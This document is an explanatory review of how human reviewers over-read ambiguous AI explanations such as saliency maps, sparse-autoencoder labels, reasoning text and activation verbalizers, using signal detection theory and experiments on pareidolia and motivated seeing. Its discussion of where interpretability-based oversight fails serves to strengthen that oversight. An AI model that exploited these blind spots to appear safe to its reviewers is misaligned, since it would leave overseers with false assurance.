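# Human over-reading of ambiguous explanations and its risk for AI oversight

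## What over-reading is and how it is measured

Over-reading means inferring more about an AI system from an explanation than the explanation supports. It matters for oversight because the people who judge whether a model is safe often work from explanations, such as coloured maps laid over images or a model's written account of its reasoning. Over-reading these can give them false assurance, which is confidence in a model's safety that the evidence does not justify.

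A reviewer is checking an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to each picture. The classifier has labeled a photo of a dog on a lawn "Siberian husky". A saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an input that supposedly mattered for the model's output, overlays the photo. The red area covers the dog, so the reviewer concludes that the model "looks at the dog" and goes on to the next picture.

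The map supports much less than that. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (Räz and Beisbart, 2022) explains that a basic saliency map is a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if parts of the image changed slightly. So for this one photograph, small changes to the red pixels would change the husky score more than small changes to the lawn would. Another picture that looks almost the same could produce quite a different map. The reviewer has also assumed that the model detects a dog there rather than, say, an outline or a patch of fur, that it does so in other photographs, and that the dog is why it outputs "husky" in particular.

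A heat map can show which pixels matter to a network's output without showing what the network does with them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two heat maps of the same dog photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look nearly identical. Nobody would conclude from the second map that the network had found a flute, so the first map is not good evidence that it had found a husky.

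*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) breaks the viewer's inference into steps. The viewer picks out the features of a beagle in the image (head, body, hind legs), compares them with what the map highlights, and, if the match is good, decides that the model predicts "beagle". This inference does not use the model's output, so a viewer satisfied with the match would answer "beagle" even if the model had predicted "grass".

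Over-reading overlaps with two older concepts, pareidolia and apophenia. Pareidolia is seeing a definite object in a random or vague stimulus, such as the man in the moon or a camel in a cloud. Karl Ludwig Kahlbaum introduced the German form of the word in 1866. Apophenia is the wider tendency to see meaningful connections among unrelated things, as gamblers do when they find patterns in lottery numbers. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term in 1958 for an early stage of schizophrenia, but the tendency is common in healthy people, who will report faces in pictures of pure noise. In over-reading, the reviewer can correctly see that the red patch covers the dog in the photograph and still be wrong about the system the map is meant to explain.

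### The explanations people read

While a saliency map concerns a single output, feature visualization concerns part of the network and produces a synthetic image that strongly activates one unit. Software typically starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels until the unit's activation is high, and a reader then names what the unit "detects". Researchers also collect the real images that activate a unit most, but a reader can misjudge which feature of those images the unit responds to. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), one filter's top images included a bird and a drilling machine. Cropping to the most activating patch showed that the filter responded to stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks beside the machine.

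Researchers who interpret language models start with activations, the long lists of numbers that make up a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits this activity into many features, few of them active at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that training rewards the SAE only for rebuilding the activity from a handful of features, whether or not a person can make sense of them. A person or another model then looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and writes a label describing what they have in common. Researchers can test a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on further text, but this test cannot distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely occurs alongside it.

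Two other kinds of explanation are written in ordinary prose. Reasoning text is what a model writes, step by step, before its answer. It reads like a person thinking aloud, and it may or may not match the computation that produced the answer. An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the version that the AI company Anthropic released in May 2026. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The text scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Anthropic chose this indirect score because nobody can check directly whether the text is accurate. The company reports that the text sometimes contains invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the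 conversation.

Šekrst and Geld object that the score measures whether a text identifies an activation, and a text can do that while describing the activation wrongly, just as the nickname "Tiny" can identify the largest man in an office. Some evidence supports their objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, whose system wrote descriptions that identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers still did better than the system at classifying the same activations, and Chalnev took the high retrieval figure mainly as a sign that the round trip works, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are good.

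### Plausible and faithful explanations

The underlying distinction is between plausible and faithful explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was right.

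By looking at an explanation, a reader can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model's computation. Checking faithfulness would require knowing the computation, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Readers instead rely on their own sense of how the task should be done. When a classifier identifies a dog in a photo, a heat map highlighting the dog seems right and one highlighting the lawn seems wrong, even though the second map would be the faithful one if the classifier relied on lawns.

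Improved task performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasons. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs accurately and still be unfaithful. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a rule based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never used race.

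Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires changing the system's input or its internals. One method erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. Another measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior when the input changes. A third intervenes inside the network. Šekrst and Geld use one such experiment as their benchmark. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, found an internal feature for Texas, and replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test, even if it looked sensible.

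*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. That seems right, and it fits the definition of over-reading, which compares what a reader takes from an explanation with what it contains. Under that definition, an approximate explanation does no harm if the reader treats it as approximate.

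### Signal detection theory

Measuring over-reading requires distinguishing between readers who cannot tell good evidence from bad and readers who are just quick to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, makes this distinction. An observer judges many cases, some with a signal and others with only noise, and answers yes or no to each. A yes is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is not. For the reviewer, a signal case is a map from a model that relies on the dog, a noise case is one from a model that does not, and "yes" means "this model uses the dog".

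The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence on a single scale. Signal cases give more on average, but both kinds vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The observer sets a threshold on the scale, the criterion, and says yes to anything above it. Two numbers then describe performance, and Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, give them in the standard form:

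d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and it is 0 when the observer cannot tell signal from noise. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. It is 0 for an observer who leans neither way and lower for one who says yes more readily.

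Suppose the reviewer says yes to 80% of the maps where the model does use the dog and to 30% of those where it does not. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(30%) is −0.52, d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37, and c is −½ × (0.84 − 0.52), or about −0.16. The reviewer can tell the two sorts of map apart fairly well and leans slightly towards yes. If c then falls to −0.60 while d′ stays at 1.37, the reviewer accepts weaker evidence for a yes but is no better at telling the maps apart. Hits rise from 80% to 90%, and false alarms rise from 30% to 47%. Anyone who counts only hits would see this as an improvement.

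Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate is informative alone, as *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) argues about research on sustained attention. A falling hit rate might mean that people perceive signals less well or that they have a stricter criterion for reporting them, and only the false alarm rate can show which. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from medicine. In 1949 the head of a radiological society drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, and researchers later traced part of the disagreement to different criteria.

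Many evaluations of AI explanations never collect data on false alarms. In a typical case, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a system that classifies chest X-rays, and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. Every map came from an image that the system had classified correctly, so we don't know how the same clinicians would have scored maps from a system that was guessing. Finding out requires a null control, which applies the same explanation method where the sought structure is known to be absent, for comparison.

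Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. They add that these assumptions cannot be tested with yes/no data, and that the assumption of equal width is particularly doubtful. Small differences in d′ between two groups of readers are therefore weak evidence that the groups differ in sensitivity.

### Three sources of over-reading

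Readers over-read because of what they expect, because of what they want, and because some material looks meaningful whatever the system does. The theory has a place for each. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, names priors and payoffs as the two main ways to shift a criterion. A prior is the probability a person gives to something before looking at the evidence, and payoffs are what the person gains or loses by each answer. For an ideal observer, one who makes the best possible use of the evidence, Landy's formula comes to this:

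c = (1/d′) × [ln(P(noise) / P(signal)) + ln(gain from being right on noise / gain from being right on signals)]

The table applies it to ideal readers who start with the reviewer's d′ of 1.37. One believes, before looking, that eight in ten maps come from models that use the dog. Another gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and gets an extra point for every yes, right or wrong, which crudely represents hoping that the model is sound. In the last row, the reader's threshold stays the same, but maps from models that ignore the dog look half a standard deviation more convincing.

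| Reader | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean either way | 75% | 25% | 1.37 | 0 |
| Expects a yes | 96% | 63% | 1.37 | −1.01 |
| Wants a yes | 93% | 55% | 1.37 | −0.80 |
| Sees more convincing empty maps | 75% | 43% | 0.87 | −0.25 |

Expectation does move people in this direction. Dijkstra and colleagues had 98 people look for faint striped patterns in flickering noise and correctly told them that a pattern would appear on either 20% or 80% of trials. Mean c was 0.60 when people expected few patterns and 0.25 when they expected many, a shift of 0.35, and d′ did not change significantly. An ideal observer with roughly the sensitivity people had in the team's first experiment would have shifted by about 1.6. So the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

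The formula also shows why ambiguous material is more dangerous than clear material. Dividing by d′ gives expectation more weight as the evidence gets weaker. At a d′ of 0.5, the ideal reader with the 80% belief says yes to 99% of the empty maps. This is sensible if the belief is right, but if the belief is wrong, the maps can do little to correct it.

The effect of hoping for a particular answer is harder to measure than the effect of payment, because hope may change what people see as well as what they report. A bias towards yes can also be sensible. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener, for whom a false alarm means an extra search and a miss could mean a bomb on the plane. The same reasoning applies to an overseer whose yes means "something is wrong here". When yes means "this model has the right reasons", a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no.

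The last source is the explanation itself. Rudin observes that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps look similar for every label and could do so even if the model were always wrong. Some methods produce sensible-looking maps from untrained networks. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* found that people more readily see a match when nearly all of a map is either hot or cold. Šekrst and Geld trace the fluent English of Anthropic's verbalizer to an initial round of training on summaries by Claude and a penalty for drifting from that style, since the reconstruction score does not require readable text. In the table, more convincing empty maps lower both d′ and c. They lower c because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint has moved. A low c alone is therefore weak evidence that a reader is eager.

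The evidence on over-reading comes from three kinds of study. In laboratory experiments on perception and motive, the experimenter knows exactly when there is nothing to see, but the material is stripes, letters or faces and has little to do with AI. User studies show people real explanations, but the researchers often have no independent knowledge of what the model computed. In tests of explanation methods on cases where there is nothing to find, researchers have that knowledge, but many of these tests involve no human readers.

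## Experiments on seeing patterns in noise

The most direct way to study false alarms is to show people material with nothing in it and count how often they report something. Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, did this with faces and letters. Their 20 volunteers, all Chinese men according to Live Science's *Why It's Perfectly Normal to See Jesus in Toast*, lay in a brain scanner and looked at squares filled with black, white and gray blobs. They first saw practice images, some with an easily seen face, some with a well-hidden one, and some with only blobs. None of the test images that followed contained a face, but the researchers told the volunteers that half did. The volunteers pressed one button if they saw a face and another if they did not. They also did the whole task with letters instead of faces, and the two sessions were a week apart. Hughes (2014), in *Why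 Do We See the Man in the Moon?*, adds that both sessions used exactly the same noise images.

The volunteers reported faces in 34% of the images when the researchers had told them to look for faces, and letters in 38% when they had been told to look for letters. Both sessions used the same set of random blobs, so what people reported seeing depended on the instructions.

These percentages are false alarm rates. The test had no real targets and therefore no hits, so d′ (sensitivity) and c (the criterion) can't be calculated. A volunteer who saw vivid faces would get the same score as one who saw little but pressed "yes" just as often because half the images supposedly contained a face. To tell these apart, the researchers had to test whether the answers depended on the images.

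### Recovering what people were looking for

They used a method called reverse correlation. For each volunteer, it averages the images in which the volunteer reported a face, pixel by pixel, and subtracts the average of the images the volunteer rejected. If the volunteer pressed buttons at random, the two averages will be almost the same and the difference will be a featureless gray. Hughes reports that the subtraction produced a crude face. For the letter task, Liu and colleagues got something like a letter. Since the blobs were random, the pattern must have come from the volunteers' choices.

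*Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2003) had already tried this with plainer material. Observers looked for the letter S in white noise, in which each pixel varies independently of its neighbors, and in a second experiment for a smile on a face. The noise contained no S, but the observers firmly believed they saw one, and reverse correlation revealed the S they had in mind. A follow-up, *Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation* (Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian, 2004), used random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that can give an impression of depth when each eye sees one of them. Two observers who did not know the experiment's purpose each judged whether a large plus sign stood out in relief. Over 20,000 trials with no plus sign, they "saw" it about half the time.

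The method needs many trials because averaging removes chance patterns slowly. With 10,000 accepted and 10,000 rejected images, the leftover randomness at each pixel is √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000), or about 1.4% of the pixel's normal variation. With 240 of each, it is about 9%, which can easily hide a faint S.

Reverse correlation shows that a dark patch in the right place made a "yes" more likely, but not how much the observer saw. Somebody who thinks "this one is a bit more S-like than the last few, and I ought to say yes sometimes" will also produce an S in the averages. Brain scans provide a little more evidence. Liu and colleagues found that the right fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to real faces, was more active when volunteers reported a face than when they reported a letter, and that people with more of this activity had more face-like averages. But the region also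 becomes active when people merely imagine or anticipate faces, so its activity doesn't establish whether the volunteers had the experience of seeing one.

Someone who collects examples of what a model does by going through ambiguous heat maps and keeping the ones that look right is doing the first half of reverse correlation. The collection will look coherent, partly because the collector chose maps that matched their own expectations.

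### How much the instructions contribute

Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, ran an earlier version of the task outside the scanner with 699 undergraduates in San Diego. Across three experiments, the students reported targets in 32%, 36% and 36% of pure-noise images, much the same as in the scanner. The instructions may have encouraged these reports. They told students that they might feel they were guessing but could be quite accurate, and added, "You should respond with the presence of a face about half the time." The students reported targets less often than that, and most were not just trying to comply, because when the researchers questioned them afterwards, the vast majority were convinced that some of the test images had contained targets.

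These students also accepted surprisingly loose patterns as faces. In the first experiment, the averages showed dark patches with no clear arrangement, though more of them were on the left. Eyes, nose and mouth appeared only in the third experiment, where the researchers drew an oval in every image to mark where a face would be.

Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023), in *No common factor for illusory percepts*, come closest to showing how many false alarms would remain without the claim about half the images. They gave Liu's images to 82 people in Austria, with similar practice, but said only that the targets in the last round would be very hard to detect. They left out the 50% figure so that people would not feel pressed to report things they had not seen. The false alarm rate dropped to about 10%, and 30% of the participants had no false alarms.

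The comparison is imperfect because Lhotka and colleagues also used different monitors and participants, and showed the images more briefly than Liu's team had. But they shortened the display to make the task harder, after pilot tests had produced few false alarms. This was meant to raise the rate, so it doesn't obviously explain the drop. Telling people that the targets are there probably accounts for a large part of the well-known "one in three". Readers get a similar message when software presents a heat map under the title "regions the model used".

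### Changing only the expectation

A better test keeps the images, the laboratory and the task the same and varies only what people expect. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, did this with walking figures. Most people immediately see a walker when twelve white dots on a black screen move like the joints of a person. Half of the animations contained such a walker, and the other half contained the same moving dots in scrambled positions. The researchers added between 24 and 192 other moving dots as noise. Seventy-four people each judged 160 two-second animations.

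Each participant was randomly assigned to hear that either 75% or 25% of the animations would contain a walker. The true figure was 50%. To make the claim believable, the short practice round contained more walkers for people who heard 75%, and everyone was reminded of their number halfway through.

People who expected many walkers said yes more readily, and the difference grew as noise increased. In the table, the gap in c is the 25% group's criterion minus the 75% group's. Cohen's d is the same gap in standard deviations and is unrelated to d′.

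| Noise dots | Gap in c | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 48 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 96 | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| 192 | 0.53 | 1.55 |

Only the widening at 192 dots was statistically significant, but the gap goes in the same direction throughout. People who expected few walkers also missed more of the real ones. This is the worrying half of the result for an overseer who is looking for signs of a dangerous habit in a model and expects to find none.

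Szymanek and colleagues also report that c rose as the noise got heavier, in both groups. They take this as evidence against an idea from the cognitive science of religion, that the mind has a "hyperactive agency detection device" which sees agents wherever the evidence is unclear. Their result is easy to misread as meaning that noise makes people more accurate about empty displays. The definitions of d′ and c can be rearranged to give

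z(false alarms) = −c − d′/2

Between the lightest and the heaviest noise, d′ fell by about 2.1, which alone would raise z(false alarms) by 1.05. The criterion rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.8, which offset only part of that increase, so false alarms still went up with noise, and misses went up much more. Both kinds of error increased because noise made walkers and scrambled dots harder to tell apart, not because it made participants more inclined to see walkers.

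Twenty-six participants worked out the study's purpose and said they had done so before the halfway point. The gap in c was 0.08 among them, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.52 among the others. This is weak evidence that knowing about the effect protects people from it. Nobody assigned people to guess the purpose, so the guessers may have been more attentive or more suspicious already. The causation could also run the other way, since people who weren't influenced by the number could more easily notice that it didn't fit the displays. Participants reported when they had guessed only at the end, from memory, and 26 people split between two conditions is a very small sample. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, but they fairly point out that if participants had merely been trying to please the experimenters, those who knew what the experimenters wanted should have shown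 the largest effect.

The team did not preregister its analysis, though an earlier preregistered experiment by some of the same researchers, on hearing voices in noise, had consistent results. A more serious gap is that no group was told the true figure of 50%. When the noise was heaviest, people may have stopped relying on what they saw and guessed based on the number they had been given.

### When it is right to rely on expectation

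Betting on the number would have been a sensible thing to do, had the number been true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says why:

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable this display would be if a walker were present than if there were none. A ratio of 1 means that the display is useless as evidence, and a ratio of 3 means that it moderately favors a walker. Someone who starts out 75% sure that a walker is present has odds of 3 to 1, and a display with a ratio of 3 raises those odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Someone who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, and the same display raises them to even odds, or 50%.

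| Belief before looking | After a ratio of 1 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |

Useless evidence should leave a person's starting belief unchanged, so two people who start 50 percentage points apart can look at the same display, reason without any mistake, and still be 50 points apart. In Szymanek's experiment the middle row was the correct one, so a participant who believed either number ended up with a wrong belief even with perfect reasoning.

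A wrong belief about how often a walker appears can make an observer less accurate. Take an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 who believes that 75% of displays contain a walker. If that is true, the observer gets 78% of the answers right, compared with 69% for one who ignores the number and favors neither answer. If the true share is 50%, the observer who believes the number gets only 61% right, and if it is 25%, only 44%, which is worse than chance. The observer reasons the same way in all three cases, and the error comes from the number. Without feedback, the observer can't tell from the displays that the number is wrong.

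Participants relied on the stated percentage less than an ideal observer would. For an ideal observer, the gap in c between believing 75% and believing 25% would be 2.2 divided by d′, or 2.2 when d′ is 1. The largest gap Szymanek and colleagues found was 0.53, a shortfall similar to the one with Dijkstra's striped patterns. Perhaps participants did not fully believe what they were told, or they learned from the displays during the experiment. Either way, these experiments do not show people ignoring what they saw in favor of what they expected.

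Counting the expectation twice is a different mistake, and it is irrational whatever the starting belief. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure that a model relies on the dog in a photograph, and looks at a heat map that seems to show a dog, largely because the reviewer expected one. The map has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the belief should stay at 75%. If the reviewer instead treats seeing the dog as independent evidence with a ratio of 3, the belief rises to 90%, and a second such map raises it to 96%. Szymanek and colleagues suggest that something like this happens with ghosts, where a false sighting strengthens the expectation of further sightings.

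### Fast detection or active interpretation

Bayes' rule describes what people should conclude, but it doesn't explain whether expectation changes what they see or only what they decide to say. Researchers disagree about what causes pareidolia. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* sets out two explanations. People may actively interpret an unclear image as a face, which takes attention and a direct look. Or the brain may have a fast face detector, also found in newborns and other primates, that responds to anything with roughly the right layout. If interpretation is responsible, the illusion should depend on the center of the gaze, where vision is sharpest, whereas a fast detector should also work at the edge of vision. The title reports an advantage in peripheral vision, which favors the detector.

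Liu and colleagues lean towards the view that signals from the front of the brain prepare the face area to find a face in the slightest hint of one. The best evidence that expectation is not the whole explanation comes from Haarsma, Deveci and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers*. They had 25 people look for faint stripes in noise. Before each display, a tone indicated which way the stripes would tilt, but half of the trials had no stripes. On 36% of these empty trials, people said they had probably or certainly seen some. Yet the tilt they reported matched the tone only 53% of the time, not significantly different from chance. The scanner could distinguish the layers of the visual cortex. Activity in the layers that receive signals from higher areas reflected the tilt people expected, while activity in the middle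 layers, which receive input coming from the eyes, reflected the tilt they falsely saw. Haarsma and colleagues conclude that such false sightings can begin as random activity in the visual system.

That conclusion is only about expectations of tilt. The participants also expected stripes of some kind, and the experiment did not vary that expectation. They had practiced for a day without a single empty trial, and afterwards they believed on average that only 14% of the test trials had been empty, when half were. Random activity may well determine which stripes a person sees, and a general belief that there are stripes may make the person ready to trust what they see.

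The two explanations can both be right, and the recent brain studies give no reason to pick one. Romagnano, Kubon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia*, found signals travelling both up from the early visual areas and back down to them while people saw faces in images. The type of image probably matters too. An electrical socket has two holes and a slot where eyes and a mouth would be, and a detector could respond to that layout alone. A square of random blobs looks much less like a face, so the viewer has to supply more. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, note that brain responses to face-like objects generally resemble responses to real faces, but that it is still unclear how far the two share the same basis.

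In oversight, the difference would matter for choosing a remedy. Correct information about how often there is something to find should help with active interpretation. It would do less about a face that appears at a glance, though the viewer can still learn to draw no conclusions from it. People do draw conclusions from such faces, even about unrelated questions such as whether they have seen a picture before. *Have you really seen this illusory face before?* (2026) found that people were readier to say they remembered a picture if it contained an illusory face. When choosing between two pictures they had never seen, they tended to pick the one with the illusory face, and they were more confident about these memories too.

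### Differences between people

People vary widely in how often they see faces in noise. *The neural correlates of illusory face perception*, a poster by Feng, Liu and colleagues, gives a standard deviation of 16 percentage points around the 34% average for faces. If the scores were normally distributed, about one person in six would have reported faces in at least half of the empty images, and about one in six in fewer than a fifth.

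Identifying these people in advance would be useful. Researchers have mostly looked at schizotypy, a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia, but the results are inconclusive. *You Don't See What I See* found that some of these traits go with both lower sensitivity and more false alarms in noisy images, as if the visual system itself were noisier. *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia* cites one sample of young adults in which schizotypy was unrelated to seeing faces in objects, and another in which people who scored high on some of the traits had a laxer criterion for reporting faces in noise. It also reports more frequent pareidolia in people with Parkinson's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies.

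Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2021), in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, found that people with more vivid mental imagery saw more faces in one kind of moving noise. They found no such link in a second kind, although people saw about as many faces overall. In Szymanek's experiment, belief in the supernatural did not predict the criterion. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, the connection between conspiracy beliefs and false alarms changed with the share of images that contained something.

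The firmest positive result comes from Lhotka and colleagues, who compared scores on a questionnaire about mild delusions with two tests of pareidolia, one using photographs and one using noise. The delusion score correlated at 0.36 with finding animals, faces and bodies in photographs of clouds, woods and objects, which accounts for about 13% of the variation between people. But the photograph score counted only the hidden figures people found, not false reports on photographs without any, so high scorers may just be good at finding figures the researchers had already identified. The noise task did count false alarms, but its scores did not correlate with any other measure, possibly because so many people made none. Lhotka and colleagues also cite a study of more than 1,000 people in which hallucination-like experiences correlated with false alarms at only 0.14, or about 2% of the variation.

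Nobody could select reliable readers of explanations on this basis. Changing the instructions seems more promising, since leaving out one sentence about the share of targets was associated with a drop from about a third to a tenth.

### From dots to explanations

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and other young adults with no relevant expertise, and they judged simple images quickly. Rieth's students had 600 milliseconds for each image. Someone auditing a model can look for as long as they like, run the tool again on another input, and ask a colleague. None of these experiments tested the effect of expertise or extra time, and it is hard to say which way either would change the results. Expertise could raise d′, which would weaken the effect of expectation, but experts may also hold their expectations more firmly than a student who has just been told a percentage.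 More time could let an auditor notice that the "face" is three blobs, or think of reasons why a face should be there.

The participants' task was also simpler than an auditor's. They only had to say whether an image contained a face, a letter or a walking figure, while an auditor has to infer something about the model from the image.

The participants also had no stake in the answer; Liu's volunteers gained nothing if there was a face in the noise. A team that has spent a year on a model, and will release it if the explanations look sound, has a reason to hope they do.

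## Experiments on seeing what one wants to see

In *See what you want to see*, Balcetis and Dunning (2006) report five studies in which they showed people an ambiguous figure, such as one that can be read as the letter B or the number 13. Participants stood to gain from one of the two readings, and they tended to report that one. Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, describe a version with animals. Participants learned that a picture of a farm animal or a sea creature would decide whether they later got something pleasant or unpleasant to eat. The picture could be seen as either a donkey or a seal, and most people reported the animal that went with the pleasant food.

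Balcetis and Dunning tried to rule out the possibility that participants saw both animals and named the convenient one. They used measures harder to fake than a spoken answer, including eye tracking and a task in which people decide whether strings of letters are words. They reported that participants were aware of only one reading when they looked, usually the one they favored. They concluded that wishes affect visual processing before anything reaches awareness.

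Signal detection theory can't distinguish someone whose hopes make them see more donkeys from someone who merely says "donkey" more often, because both will have a lower c (criterion). Researchers have since tried to separate the two by modeling how long people take to answer and by looking for signs of what people see that don't depend on what they say.

### Bets on faces and scenes

In an experiment published in 2019, thirty people lay in a brain scanner, looked at blends of a face and a scene, and judged which was stronger in each. A correct answer earned 10 cents. Before each image, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents that it would be mostly face or mostly scene. The participant won 40 cents if the teammate was right and lost 40 cents if not. The bet depended only on the true mixture, not on the participant's answer, and participants knew that the teammate had not seen the image. The bet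 therefore gave participants a reason to want one answer to be true, but no reason to choose it.

Reading the word "face" might make people think of faces, so on other trials an opponent made the bet and the participant won if the opponent was wrong. After an opponent bet on "face", people leaned towards "scene", as expected if they were influenced by what they hoped to see rather than by the word.

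The bias was modest. For a blend that people would otherwise split evenly, the reported effect implies they would answer "scene" about 46% of the time when the teammate had bet on a face and 54% when the teammate had bet on a scene. People with a stronger bias got fewer answers right and earned less (r = −0.49), as expected if the bets contain no information. The researchers found the same behavior in 28 more people outside the scanner.

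### The drift diffusion model

To find out where the bias came from, the researchers used the drift diffusion model, which treats a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence. Each moment of looking pushes the total up, towards "scene", or down, towards "face". The person answers when the total reaches an upper or a lower boundary. Over a short time,

change in total = v × time + random noise

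where v, the drift rate, depends on what is in the image. The total begins at a starting point, z, somewhere between the boundaries.

Hope could move the starting point closer to the welcome answer, so that less evidence is needed to reach it. Researchers usually call this a response bias, because it is there before the image appears. Hope could also change the drift rate, so that evidence for the welcome answer builds up faster from the same image. Many researchers consider this a bias in perception.

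Either bias can produce the same percentage of welcome answers, but they differ in timing. For example, suppose the blend is evenly balanced, the boundaries are at 0 and 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. A person who starts at 1.2 instead of 1 will say "scene" 60% of the time, and so will a person who starts at 1 with a drift of 0.2 towards "scene".

| Source of the bias | "Scene", all answers | Fastest fifth | Slowest fifth |
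|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 82% | 50% |
| Drift rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A head start affects quick answers most, because noise drowns it out if the person takes longer. A drift bias keeps adding to the total for as long as the person looks.

The team fitted four versions of the model to its data and scored them on a measure that penalizes complexity, with lower scores being better. The version with both biases scored 12,535, the one with only a drift bias 12,546, the one with only a starting-point bias 12,619, and the one with neither 12,735. Most of the improvement came from the drift bias. The evidence for a shifted starting point was weaker, and the 95% interval for the shift just included zero.

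A drift bias need not be perceptual, though. Wolf and colleagues point out that an inclination to give one answer could grow while the person is looking, which would also show up as a change in drift. Changes in drift also appear when rewards affect people's movements without any perceptual judgment. The researchers who ran the face–scene experiment had themselves made the point about a growing inclination, which is why they also looked at the scans.

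The researchers trained a classifier to tell from activity in the visual areas whether a person was seeing a face or a scene. For the same mixture of face and scene, the classifier's output shifted slightly towards "scene" when the person was hoping for a scene. People with a larger shift in brain activity also had a larger bias in their answers (r = 0.69). Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, correlated instead with the starting-point bias, and it rose before the image appeared. A later review, *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, draws on such findings to argue that motivation affects perception and action through separate brain systems.

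The separation is less clear than this suggests. In the visual areas, the shift in activity was significantly related to the drift bias (standardized coefficient 0.49) and not to the starting-point bias (0.26), but with 30 people these coefficients are not clearly different. The images also stayed on the screen for four seconds, long enough for people to look around. A person hoping for a face might have looked at its eyes, and the visual areas would then have responded more to the face because more of it was in view.

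### Measures that do not rely on the answer

Wolf and colleagues looked to smooth pursuit, the steady eye movement that follows a moving object, for a better sign of what people see. People can't easily fake it, and it matches the motion they perceive more closely than the motion on the retina. Twenty people watched two dots cross the screen one after the other and said which was faster. The researchers also worked out which dot the eyes had followed faster. Without any special reward, the two measures agreed closely (r = 0.95).

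In a second block, a correct answer paid 10 cents for one dot and 1 cent for the other. If the reward had made the better-paid dot look faster, people's eyes should have followed it faster too. On an index where 0 means no bias, people's answers shifted by 1.75 and their eye movements by 0.04. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the reward changed people's answers but not what they saw. The eye-movement estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.9 to 1.0, so the bias in eye movements could have been about half as large as the bias in answers, but probably not equal to it.

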